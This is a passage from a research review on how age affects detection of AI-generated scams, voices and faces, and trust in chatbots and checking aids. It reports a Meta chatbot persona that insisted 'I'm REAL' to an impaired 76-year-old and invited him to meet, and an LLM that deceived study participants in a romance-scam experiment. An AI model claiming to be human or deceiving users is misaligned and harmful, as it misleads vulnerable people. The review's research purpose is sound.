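That is about 12 people, so the rate among similar volunteers could easily be from 6% to 18%. More importantly, the test had no younger participants. If 25-year-olds had clicked 15% of the time, the older volunteers would look careful by comparison. The test also had no human-written emails, so it can't show that AI made the scams more persuasive. Heiding had earlier found that ChatGPT's emails could be as effective as human-written ones, but he tested those on university students.

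The 11% isn't directly comparable to the 5.8% success rate that Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, found for simulated scam emails its clients sent to their employees. The emails were different, the recipients were at work, and Proofpoint counted emails while Reuters counted people.

People who click also don't necessarily lose money. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on an offer of discounts for older people and later told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount. He had come closer to losing money the previous Christmas, when he gave his card details to a real scammer and his bank blocked the $200 charge.

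*Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026) compared two age groups. In the study, 106 young adults, mostly students, and 108 older people with an average age of 70 judged 48 emails, half of them scams. Some participants learned about common signs of a scam between the first round of 24 emails and the second. The table covers both rounds.

| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 54–81 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam emails recognised as scams | 74% | 73% |
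| Legitimate emails recognised as legitimate | 60% | 55% |

The older group's only clear disadvantage was that it mistook more legitimate emails for scams. Being too suspicious might make older people miss a genuine message from their bank, but not lose their savings. The calculated d′, which measures the ability to tell scams from legitimate emails, was about 0.9 for the young adults and 0.7 for the older people, and Alberts and colleagues found no significant age difference in this ability.

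The older participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, so they were probably more at ease online than most people of 70. Everyone also knew they were looking for scams, which made the scams much easier to spot.

The experiment's emails came from real inboxes, an earlier study and websites that collect examples of phishing, and the researchers didn't set out to include AI-written ones. One warning sign they taught was misspelling, which is rare in LLM-written text. If older people rely more on spelling mistakes to spot scams, AI could create an age gap that this experiment would have missed.

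Susceptibility also depends on the type of scam. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), a study of AI help against scam messages, found that participants under 25 were much worse than older ones at recognising fake job offers. Young people are more likely to be looking for a first job, so such an offer may seem less strange to them. A test that used only job scams could therefore make young people seem more gullible than they are in general, and a test that used only fake pension notices might do the same for older people. Alberts and colleagues note that earlier studies have had conflicting results on whether susceptibility rises with age, falls or stays the same, and differences in the scams tested may be one reason.

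### Synthetic voices

The clearest evidence of an age gap in recognizing computer-generated voices comes from *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025). Listeners heard sentences spoken either by people or by Google's speech software and judged which they had heard. In three separate comparisons, people aged 53 to 79 mistook the software for a human more often than people aged 21 to 38 did. In the largest, with 161 listeners, the groups' average d′, a measure of how well listeners told software from human speech, differed by one standard deviation. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen younger listener would do better than a randomly chosen older one about three times in four.

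Hearing loss does not seem to explain why older people are worse at identifying synthetic speech. It usually starts with high-pitched sounds, where synthetic speech has less detail, so Herrmann and Cui removed the high frequencies from some recordings. This should have reduced younger listeners' advantage if they had been relying on those frequencies, but the gap remained. The ability to recognise emotions, such as anger or sadness, from tone of voice was a better predictor. Older people were worse at this on average, though it explained only part of the age difference.

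In a larger experiment, listeners' age had no significant effect on either of two tests of how well they detected AI voice clones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied the voices of 220 people with a commercial cloning service. They asked 300 listeners whether each recording was real or AI-generated, and the listeners correctly identified about 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones. Another 304 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When a pair contained a real voice and its clone, they judged the two to be the same person about 80% of the time.

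The estimate for the real-or-AI test is fairly precise. If the trend with age were steady, a 40-year age difference would change the odds of a correct answer by less than a fifth in either direction. But the 604 listeners had an average age of 35, and few can have been over 65, so a decline that starts late in life would barely show. The clones may also have been harder to spot than Google's voices, which would leave older listeners little room to do worse than young ones, who did only a little better than guessing.

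Voices in scam calls may be even harder to identify as human or AI. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 listeners on recordings of people and speech software reading the same four scam-call openings, on topics such as a bank problem or a lottery win. The listeners identified the source correctly only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. With so few listeners, and only two human and two artificial voices, the result may reflect those particular voices more than people's general ability. The study didn't compare age groups. But if larger studies also find that hardly anyone can recognise synthetic speech, the age gap in recognising it will matter less.

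In all these experiments, the listeners heard strangers. A criminal who imitates a grandchild has a harder task, because people know the voices of their friends and family well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raises the possibility that a clone that fools a stranger would not convince someone who knows the speaker. But the call may come over a bad line, with the supposed grandchild in tears, and few people calmly assess a voice in those circumstances.

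Some older people don't rely on their own hearing to detect a cloned voice. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter et al., 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over about deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people. Participants often turned to people they trusted to work out whether something was a scam. If a caller sounds like a grandson, calling the grandson's own number to check works however good the clone is, but this is less useful to someone who has nobody to call.

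### Synthetic faces

A scammer posing as an admirer or financial adviser usually needs a photograph, and older people are worse at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 a set of 20 portraits, some real and some made with ChatGPT or Google's Imagen 3. On average, people judged 85% correctly. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and 0.2 points among those using computers. Participants chose their own device and few of the older ones used a computer, so the smaller screen may not be the cause of the steeper decline among phone users.

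*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) gives the sensitivity of each age group in what appears to be the same experiment:

| Age | 20s | 30s | 40s | 50s | 60s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average d′ | 2.33 | 2.27 | 1.76 | 1.24 | 0.87 |

With no bias towards either answer, a d′ of 2.33 corresponds to about 88% correct and 0.87 to about 67%. There was almost no bias at any age. People in their sixties found it harder than people in their twenties to tell whether a face was real, but they were no more inclined to call one real.

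This fits poorly with a common explanation of why scams work on older people. Natalie Ebner, who studies elder fraud at the University of Florida, told Think Global Health that older adults have a stronger "truth bias", a tendency to assume that what they see and hear is honest. Such a bias may well matter in a conversation, but it would make people accept more real faces as well as more fake ones.

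Ebner's team found something similar in *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They asked 61 people aged 18 to 37 and 86 people aged 60 to 89 to rate faces from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real).

| Average rating | Aged 18–37 | Aged 60–89 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| AI-generated faces | 0.43 | 1.28 |

Both groups found the fakes more convincing than the real photographs, and the older group much more so. The two groups rated the real photographs almost identically. The fakes may have seemed more convincing partly because the researchers removed AI-generated faces with obvious flaws but picked the real photographs at random. That can't easily explain the age gap, because both groups saw the same kinds of picture. Participants lay in a brain scanner and had three seconds to enter each rating. The computer recorded a neutral answer if they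 missed the deadline, so slow responses would have pulled the older group's ratings towards zero rather than up to 1.28.

*Investigating age-related differences in ability to distinguish between original and manipulated images* (2022) found that older adults were less accurate than younger and middle-aged adults at telling original pictures from ones doctored without AI. Older adults were also more likely to look for inconsistent shadows and lighting, which didn't help.

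Children may be no better than older people at recognizing AI-generated content. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, adults correctly distinguished human-made from AI-generated material 59% of the time and children 49%, about the rate expected from guessing. *Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images* (*Journal of Applied Gerontology*, June 2026) compares children directly with older adults, but such a comparison doesn't measure how far either group falls behind working-age adults.

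However large these gaps are, recognising AI is a different skill from recognising a scam. Someone who correctly judges a photograph to be real is no safer if a criminal stole it from a stranger's profile. Nor does a synthetic voice on the phone prove that a call is a scam, since many honest companies use them. People protect themselves by noticing suspicious behaviour, such as a new friend starting to talk about cryptocurrency.

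### Scams that take weeks

Romance scams depend on long conversations, which an LLM can keep up. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people, mostly from a university, exchanged messages for a week with two partners. Participants believed that both were human, but one was an AI. At the end, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more.

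The two partners recommended different apps, which may explain some of the difference, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Gressel and colleagues suggest that people with less digital experience than their participants could be more vulnerable. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare age groups. It does show that people who are probably good with computers can spend a week talking to an AI without realising it. The conversations did contain clues, since 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which partner was the AI once they learned that one of them had been.

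Victims of romance scams don't always end the relationship when they discover the truth. One victim told Think Global Health that the bot didn't really love them, but added, "She texts me when I wake up." The victim's children didn't call even once a month. Better scam detection would do little to help someone in that position.

### A chatbot persona that claimed to be real

In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit a woman in New York who was actually "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona Meta had created and offered on Facebook Messenger. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the chat transcript and interviews with his family.

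Wongbandue had had a stroke years earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening. The chatbot flirted with him, proposed a meeting and gave him an address and a door code. He asked repeatedly whether it was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL". His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. That evening he fell while hurrying to catch a train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

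A warning at the top of the conversation said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the persona's name, next to a blue tick of the kind Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. Wongbandue tried to check whether the persona was real, but he did so by asking the chatbot. Meta declined to comment on his death.

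No criminal was after his money, so this wasn't a scam in the ordinary sense. It also falls between two of the categories above, because Meta offered Billie openly as an AI character, but he seems to have believed he was talking to a woman and so wasn't knowingly relying on a chatbot. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if Billie hadn't claimed to be real. His confusion clearly made him more vulnerable, and many 76-year-olds aren't impaired in this way. A single case can't show how often older people believe such a persona, or whether they believe it more often than lonely 30-year-olds.

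### What fraud statistics count

Alberts and colleagues cite figures showing that the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, received more than 2.4 million fraud reports in 2022, with losses of nearly $8.8 billion. The median reported loss was $1,000 for people aged 70 and over and $550 for young adults. Reuters cites FBI data showing that Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024.

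None of these figures is the chance that a given scam deceives a given person. Reported losses are the product of several things:

$$\text{reported losses} = \text{people} \times \text{attempts per person} \times \text{share that succeed} \times \text{share reported} \times \text{average loss}$$

Only the share of scam attempts that succeed measures how easily people are deceived. In the invented example below, that share is the same for both groups. The only real figures are the losses per victim, which are the two medians from 2022.

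| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Scam attempts per person | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts that succeed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Victims | 100 | 200 |
| Victims who report it | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 10 | 40 |
| Loss per victim | $550 | $1,000 |
| Reported losses | $5,500 | $40,000 |

The older group makes four times as many reports and reports losing seven times as much money, even though its members are no easier to fool. The differences arise because criminals approach them more often, they have more to lose, and they are more willing to report scams. With other numbers, the same calculation could hide a real difference. For instance, if older victims were too ashamed to report scams, the statistics would make them look safer than they are.

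In the FBI data, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose more than eightfold in a single year. Older Americans' susceptibility to scams can't have grown that much in a year, so most of the rise must come from more attempts, more reporting or a change in how people or officials classify complaints. AI may have contributed by making scams cheaper to send, but these totals don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. Working out how often scams succeed at each age would also require counting the failures, and few people report an email they deleted.

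## Do the differences come from ageing, generation or experience?

A 70-year-old in 2026 has lived 45 years longer than a 25-year-old, was born 45 years earlier, and has probably used chatbots much less. Any of these differences could explain why the two respond differently to a chatbot, and studies that test each person once can't easily separate their effects.

What happens next depends on which explanation is right. If ageing causes the difference, today's 25-year-olds will come to resemble today's 70-year-olds, but they won't if the cause is generational. If the cause is experience, the difference could shrink within a few years as more older people use chatbots.

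### Why one survey can't separate ageing from generation

A simple identity links the three dates involved:

$$\text{age} = \text{year of study} - \text{year of birth}$$

In a single survey, everyone is studied in the same year, so a person's age fixes their year of birth. Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that a steady difference between age groups therefore equals the effect of being a year older minus the effect of being born a year later, and that infinitely many pairs of effects produce the same difference.

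Repeating the survey is of limited help. Suppose that in 2026, 25-year-olds accept 30% of a chatbot's wrong answers, and that this share rises by 0.4 percentage points per year of age, to 48% at 70. Researchers then run the same test in 2046.

| Wrong answers accepted | Aged 25 | Aged 45 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | 38% | 48% |
| 2046, if only ageing matters | 30% | 38% | 48% |
| 2046, if only generation matters | 22% | 30% | 40% |
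| 2046, if ageing matters and everyone improves by 8 points | 22% | 30% | 40% |

People who are 25 in 2026 will be 45 in 2046. Their rate rises from 30% to 38% if only ageing matters, and stays at 30% if only generation matters. But the last two rows are identical. People might accept more errors as they age while better public knowledge of chatbots lowers everyone's rate, which would look exactly like a generation effect. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* points out that this problem remains even if researchers follow several birth cohorts over time or observe a whole population.

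Researchers can still limit the range of possible explanations by adding an assumption, an approach Fosse and Winship call bounding. Suppose they obtain the 22%, 30% and 40% in the table, and have good evidence that the general improvement was at most 2 points over the 20 years. People born in 2001 stayed at 30%, so ageing can have added at most 2 points to their rate, or 0.1 points a year. Ageing would then explain no more than a quarter of the original difference between age groups.

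Sudden changes are also easier to attribute than steady ones. If acceptance of wrong answers rises steeply at about age 75 in both surveys, ageing is the likely cause, but if the steep rise has moved to age 95 in the later survey, it is specific to the generation born around 1951.

The Pew Research Center now compares generations only when it has data on each one at a similar stage of life, which usually means decades of data. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nobody has such data for chatbots. Pew also suggests grouping people by their age when a technology arrived, which makes sense here. People who were 15 and 25 when ChatGPT appeared both belong to Generation Z, but only the 15-year-olds could use it for school homework.

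Research on generations at work gives reason for caution about attributing differences between age groups to generation. The National Academies' *Are Generational Categories Meaningful Distinctions for Workforce Management?* (2020) drew on more than 500 articles and concluded that the differences they reported were more likely to reflect age or changing conditions than generation. It also found no empirical justification for the birth years used to separate generations.

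### Does generation fit the data better than age?

Cohn and colleagues, whose youngest participants found a chatbot the least human-like, tried to distinguish generation from age with statistics. They analysed each rating once with participants' ages in years and once with their four generations. They then compared the two models by AICc, a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. (A third model put the generations in order, but it nearly always tied with the second because it fits the same four averages.)

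| Rating | Better model | Margin (AICc points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Generation | 20.1 |
| Human-likeness | Generation | 3.0 |
| Trustworthiness | Generation | 2.9 |
| Emotional trust | Age in years | 7.5 |
| Riskiness of an error | Age in years | 9.6 |
| Intention to check | Age in years | 17.4 |

Cohn and colleagues consider the result for human-likeness consistent with generational cohort theory, the idea that the events and technologies of people's youth shape their attitudes for life. The result is equally consistent with ageing. The model with age in years can only fit a straight line, while the model with generations can fit a separate level for each group. A straight line describes neither human-likeness nor accuracy ratings well, because human-likeness rose from Generation Z to Millennials and then barely changed, and accuracy ratings were higher in the middle generations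 than in the youngest and oldest.

The effect of ageing doesn't have to be a straight line either. Fosse and Winship give the example of vocabulary, which may grow in early adulthood and shrink in old age. Cohn and colleagues didn't test a curve for age, which would have been a fairer comparison for the generation model. Even if the generation model had fit the data better than a curve, a jump between people born in 1996 and 1997 would be more convincing evidence of a generational difference, and it is hard to think of a reason to expect one.

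The comparisons that favour the age model are not good evidence of ageing. The generation model has to estimate eight more numbers, because it also lets the effects of the voice and the wording differ by generation, and this adds a penalty of about 16 points. If neither age nor generation mattered, the extra numbers would still improve the generation model's fit by chance, but only enough to offset about half of the penalty. The age model would therefore score better by about 8 points.

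Something like this happened with whether participants called the system "knowledgeable", which had no clear relationship with age even though the age model won by 6.1 points. The age model's 7.5-point margin for emotional trust therefore shows only that sorting people into generations added little. The generation model won narrowly for human-likeness despite the same penalty, so that result is stronger evidence than its margin suggests, but only that the relationship with age isn't a straight line.

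### Memory and processing speed

Age and year of birth are proxies for causes such as memory, schooling or practice with computers, some of which researchers can measure directly.

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, declines with age, and so does processing speed. Either decline could make it harder to compare a long answer with what one already knows. In the Kobe experiment, older people were somewhat more likely than students to change a moral judgement after reading ChatGPT's counterargument. The older group also scored lower than the students on a test of remembering digits (25 versus 35) and a timed symbol-copying test (67 versus 104), but their vocabulary scores were close (34 versus 36).

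Among the older participants, those who reversed their judgement in the footbridge dilemma had lower test scores than those who didn't. According to Tamura and colleagues' figures, the two groups differed most clearly in finding what two words have in common and in completing visual patterns. If fading memory and speed explained the reversals, the clearest differences should have been on the tests of memory and speed. Symbol-copying was the only test without a clear difference. Those who reversed also knew fewer words and facts, although such knowledge usually declines little in old age. This looks at least as much like a difference in general ability or education as an effect of ageing.

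How much education people have also depends partly on their generation. All the younger participants were at university, while 26 of the 74 older ones had finished their education at high school. *Within-Cohort Age-Related Differences in Cognitive Functioning* observes that if differences in ability came mainly from people's year of birth, the differences should be much larger between birth cohorts than within one. The Kobe team tested everyone at about the same time, so its data don't allow that comparison.

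### Lessons from older automation

Before chatbots, researchers studied how people of different ages trusted driving aids and other automated systems. *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments in which older people relied too much on imperfect automation. Rovira and colleagues suggest that people with less working memory find it harder to notice a system's errors and use them to update their estimate of its reliability.

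In their own experiment, 86 adults aged 18 to 51 and 52 aged 65 to 87 read eight short stories about a self-driving car. In one, the car takes its owner to the library without trouble. In another, the owner has a broken foot, and the car fails to detect a small cone marking a closed road and drives through. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the car.

The two groups did not clearly differ in average trust, but a failure lowered the younger group's trust by about 0.6 points more than the older group's (p = .027). Working memory is an unlikely explanation, because each story plainly described what the car had done, and participants didn't have to spot the failure or keep track of earlier ones. The younger group was also recruited from a website for paid online tasks, so the groups may have differed in relevant ways other than age.

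*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust* reports a similar pattern for signals that automated vehicles show to pedestrians. Older participants rated the signals higher for trust and usefulness than younger participants did, even after repeated malfunctions, and their acceptance fell less. These ratings don't show which participants would have crossed the road.

Stated distrust conflicted with experimental results in this field too. In surveys that Rovira and colleagues cite, 41% of older adults were very concerned about riding in a fully self-driving car, compared with 21% of younger adults.

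It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots today. A chatbot's wrong answer may look right, which makes it harder to notice than a car driving through a barrier. In *When AI Persuades*, misleading explanations from an AI lowered trust more in the older age groups than in the younger ones. The older group in the car experiment was also born in 1954 or earlier, so people who turned 65 in 2026 belong to a later birth cohort.

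### Handing over mental effort

*Cognitive offloading* means using an outside tool to save mental effort, as when people write a shopping list. Tamura and colleagues propose that older people may use an LLM's reasoning in this way. They cite earlier findings that older people use more reminders than younger people in memory tasks, and that LLMs can make decisions feel easier for older people.

The Kobe results provide only limited support. Participants who found a dilemma harder were more likely to reverse, and each extra point on a five-point difficulty scale raised the odds by about 40%. But the older group found the dilemmas no harder than the students did, so difficulty can't explain the difference between them.

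The experiment's participants also did not choose to hand over a task, and the easiest response to ChatGPT's argument was to repeat their first answer. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that a wish to save effort could have made older people less likely to change their minds. They predicted the opposite but did not register that prediction in advance. Because the theory could explain either result, the one they found gives it little support.

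A better test would let people decide when to consult a chatbot and would vary how much work it saves them. If older people accepted more wrong answers than younger people only when checking took a lot of effort, offloading would be a good explanation for the age difference.

### Emotionally positive goals

According to *socioemotional selectivity theory*, people give more weight to emotionally meaningful goals as they age and pay more attention to positive information. An older person might therefore respond more to a chatbot's warmth and less to its mistakes.

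Cohn and colleagues describe two experiments that fit the first half of this idea. In one, older people (average age 66) found an emotionally expressive virtual assistant more empathic and trustworthy than younger people (average age 24) did. In the other, people aged 65 to 80 were more accepting of a voice assistant when it spoke informally, while formality made no difference to people aged 50 to 64.

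Their own results fit the theory less well. Baby Boomers found the chatbot relatively human-like but doubted its accuracy, and there was no sign that adding a voice affected them more than others. The Kobe results also give the theory little support, since ChatGPT's arguments in that study were deliberately kept free of emotional appeals.

The theory attributes the shift in goals to a sense that time is limited, which a 40-year-old with a serious illness may have and a healthy 75-year-old may not. Researchers could ask people how much time they feel they have left and test whether their answers predict their response to a warm chatbot better than their age does.

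### Confidence and knowledge

The older participants in Kobe were more confident than the students, so doubt about their own judgement can't explain why they reversed more often to follow the chatbot.

Confidence may matter more for whether people ask an AI for advice than for whether they follow it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's confidence in themselves and in the AI predicted whether they asked, but their overall opinion of the AI was unrelated to how much they relied on the advice once they had it. An older person who is confident in her own answers may rarely consult a chatbot but still believe it when she does.

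Knowledge should protect people from false answers, and older people have had longer to acquire it, but they don't always know more. The Kobe students slightly outscored the older group on general knowledge, 18 to 16. Knowledge also depends on a generation's schooling and on how much people read in a given period, so even a clear advantage for older people wouldn't be purely an effect of age.

The topic a person asks about probably matters most. A retired nurse may notice that a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose, but miss an error about phone contracts that her grandson would spot. Experiments that ask everyone the same questions can therefore favour one age group by accident. To avoid this, researchers could first test what participants know about each topic, then compare people of different ages with similar knowledge.

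### Familiarity with AI

People who are familiar with a technology often trust it more. Alasmari, Alruwaili and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, surveyed 335 people and found more trust among those who knew AI well and used technology often. Older respondents were more sceptical, especially about medical uses. *Understanding Elderly Drivers’ Perception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports that older people who have used driver assistance systems trust new ones more. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* examines reliance rather than stated trust, and finds that people who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more on its advice.

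None of this shows that practice makes people more trusting, since those who trust AI have more reason to use it. Alasmari and colleagues also recruited through universities and their own social networks, so their older respondents may have been unusually comfortable with technology.

If experience does increase reliance, older people should rely on chatbots less, because they have less experience with them. The Kobe experiment's results tended to show the opposite, even though most of the students but few of the older participants had ever used an LLM. Tamura and colleagues suggest that some older participants may have found ChatGPT authoritative because it was new to them.

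Prior use did not predict who reversed, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the experiment had little power to separate experience from age. It included only nine younger people who had never used an LLM and nine older people who had. In the switch dilemma, the confidence interval for the effect of experience runs from less than half the odds of reversing to four times the odds. The question about prior use was also yes or no, which put a student who used ChatGPT every day in the same category as one who had tried it once.

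Experience is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can give it to people but can't change their age. They could recruit older people who have never used a chatbot, give half of them three months of practice, and then show everyone the same right and wrong answers. If the practised group caught more errors, lack of experience would be part of the problem. If it accepted more answers of both kinds, familiarity would be making people less careful.

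### Following the same people

Cohn and colleagues and the Kobe team each studied their participants at a single point in time. Pew's figures on the rise in chatbot use compare age groups at two dates, so they don't show how individuals changed. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* leaves open how people's reliance changes as they gain experience, particularly when they encounter errors.

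Testing the same people repeatedly would help answer that question sooner than the question about ageing. In the invented example, three years of ageing would add only 1.2 points to the share of wrong answers people accept. If the share fell by 10 points instead, ageing could not be the cause. The likely causes would be experience, better public knowledge or changes in the chatbots. Researchers could rule out changes in the chatbots by using the same stored answers each time. They could also test a new group of beginners each year to see how people respond without the practice.

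A study lasting 20 years would capture more ageing, but it would also capture 20 years of changes in society. Participants whose health declines are also more likely to drop out, which would make ageing look less harmful than it is.

The comparison with beginners will be harder to make later, because people who have never used a chatbot are becoming rarer at every age.

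## Which aids to checking work, and for whom?

Aids that make people act, such as giving their own answer first or clicking a button to check the evidence, seem to work better than labels and reminders. Researchers know much less about which ages each aid helps, because most studies have tested a single age group or combined the results for adults of all ages. The main exception is an Australian trial of short lessons about ChatGPT. The lessons made people less willing to ask it risky health questions, and this effect did not clearly differ between younger and older adults.

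### Source labels and reminders

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested source labels and a reminder on 200 Chinese adults aged 60 and over (average age about 68). Each participant saw screenshots of two chatbot answers, one about a travel or service decision and one about poor sleep. Half saw only the answers. The other half also saw source labels under each answer and a short reminder that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, with advice to check authoritative sources and consult professionals where appropriate.

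| | Answers only | With labels and reminder | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to check (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.72 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1–7) | 5.03 | 4.97 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.03) |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1–7) | 5.39 | 5.20 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) |
| Understanding of the answers (0–8) | 6.32 | 6.33 | −0.13 (−0.43 to 0.16) |
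| Opened the source panel | 27% | 42% | odds ratio 1.76 (0.95 to 3.27) |

Participants' intention to check rose by about half a standard deviation, but they were almost as willing as before to follow the answers. Some of the rise may be politeness, because the message had recommended checking other sources and consulting professionals, and participants were then asked whether they would do those things. A third of them also had help from a relative or an interviewer, who sometimes read the message aloud. Among the 134 who completed the survey alone, the effect was smaller (0.22) and its confidence interval included zero.

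Yu and colleagues measured only one behaviour, opening the source panel, which both groups could do. The raw gap between the groups was 15 percentage points, a little larger than chance would usually produce. However, 30% of the group with the reminder had been to college, compared with 14% of the other group. After adjustment for education and other differences, the interval around the estimate included no effect.

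People who opened the panel could not have used it to check the answers, because its labels had names such as "authoritative source A" and pointed to no real source. The researchers kept the labels generic to avoid suggesting that anyone had vetted the answers, but if a real chatbot put such a label under a false answer, the answer would look better supported than it was. Perceived trustworthiness fell slightly in this trial, so the labels did no obvious harm. But they always appeared with the warning, so their effect alone is unknown.

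### An index that doesn't measure calibration

Yu and colleagues also calculated a "trust calibration index":

$$\text{index} = z(\text{intention to rely}) - z(\text{intention to check})$$

Here z is a person's distance from the sample's average, in standard deviations. Yu and colleagues treat a higher index as a greater risk of over-reliance. The index averaged 0.29 in the group that saw only the answers and −0.29 in the group with the reminder. About four fifths of this difference comes from the reminder group's higher intention to check, so the index mostly reflects the result in the first row of the table.

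Both answers in this trial were cautious and contained no errors, so participants never had to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier invented test, Ines caught two of a chatbot's three wrong answers and Paul caught none. Both would still have an index of zero if they reported average intentions to rely and to check. A third person who intended to check everything and follow nothing would have an excellent index, even if she rejected every right answer.

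The index compares each person with the sample's average, so it averages zero across the whole sample however much people over-rely. Since the answers were sound, relying on them less would have been a step towards under-reliance. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the index exploratory.

No younger people took part. Among the older participants, the reminder's effect did not clearly depend on digital skills, but this estimate is imprecise. Each extra point on the five-point skills scale could have raised or lowered the effect by about 0.2, which is most of the average effect.

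### A button that checks the evidence

Liao and Sundar's experiment in *Chat but Verify* comes closer to testing whether an aid prevents over-reliance, because it gave every participant a false answer. They told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a list. One of the false answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

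Participants used an assistant whose style was either more or less conversational. They also had either no help with checking, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button they could click to check the evidence, or the same kind of button that they had to click before going on. Each of the eight combinations had about 60 people.

People found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. A chatty style seems to keep this assumption from coming to mind, so people have one less reason to doubt the assistant.

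McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, an account from Penn State University, that the warning icon was not enough to offset this. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it. That is a high rate compared with the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where people had to find their own sources and 63 of 199 consulted none except AI tools. The tasks differed, but clicking once is clearly less work than searching.

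The results for the optional button need careful interpretation because people chose whether to click. If sceptical people were more likely to click, those who clicked would report less trust than those who didn't, even if the button had no effect. The required button is a fairer test because everyone given it had to click, so researchers can compare that whole group with people who had no button.

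Every answer was also false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement, even if the button only made people doubt everything and did not help them find errors. Neither the paper's abstract nor Penn State's account compares younger and older participants.

### Answering first

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts automatic acceptance, for instance by making people give their own answer before they see the AI's. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier experiments and concludes that forcing functions reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions.

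Explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. For example, an explanation of a maze can show a route that a person can trace with a finger. A false explanation of why ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would help only someone who already knew enough to see the error.

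People dislike being forced to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot therefore has a reason to choose a weaker method.

A pause may also achieve little if people don't use it to consult another source. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* describes nine people who relied heavily on an LLM during a quiz, yet paused for a long time before typing and edited their messages. Some heavy users took their doubts back to the LLM that had given the answer, and one reported that its replies had persuaded them. Similarly, Thongbue Wongbandue asked "Big sis Billie" itself whether it was real.

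Neither *AI Watchdog* nor *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports whether these devices work equally well for younger and older people, but there are reasons to expect differences. A fixed delay of ten seconds would hold up a fast reader, but could end before a slow reader had finished the answer. Asking people for their own answer first doesn't depend on reading speed, but it may put off those who came to the chatbot because they had no idea what the answer was. The experiments mostly involved single decisions, and according to *AI Watchdog* there is no known test of cognitive forcing against manipulation in longer conversations.

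### Explanations from a voice assistant

In two 2026 studies, older Americans said which explanations they liked from a voice assistant at home. Their preferences depended on the situation and on the assistant's manner, but neither study tested whether explanations helped people notice mistakes.

Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues interviewed 23 people aged 65 to 78 for *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug* (2026). Twelve had mild cognitive impairment, and the other 11 were their partners. Participants looked at storyboards in which an assistant gave a routine reminder or an emergency alert and then explained why. When the assistant reminded the user to stretch, it might explain that the user had mentioned feeling sore, that a smartwatch showed an hour on the couch, that the user hadn't moved around all morning, or that the assistant was "about 85% confident".

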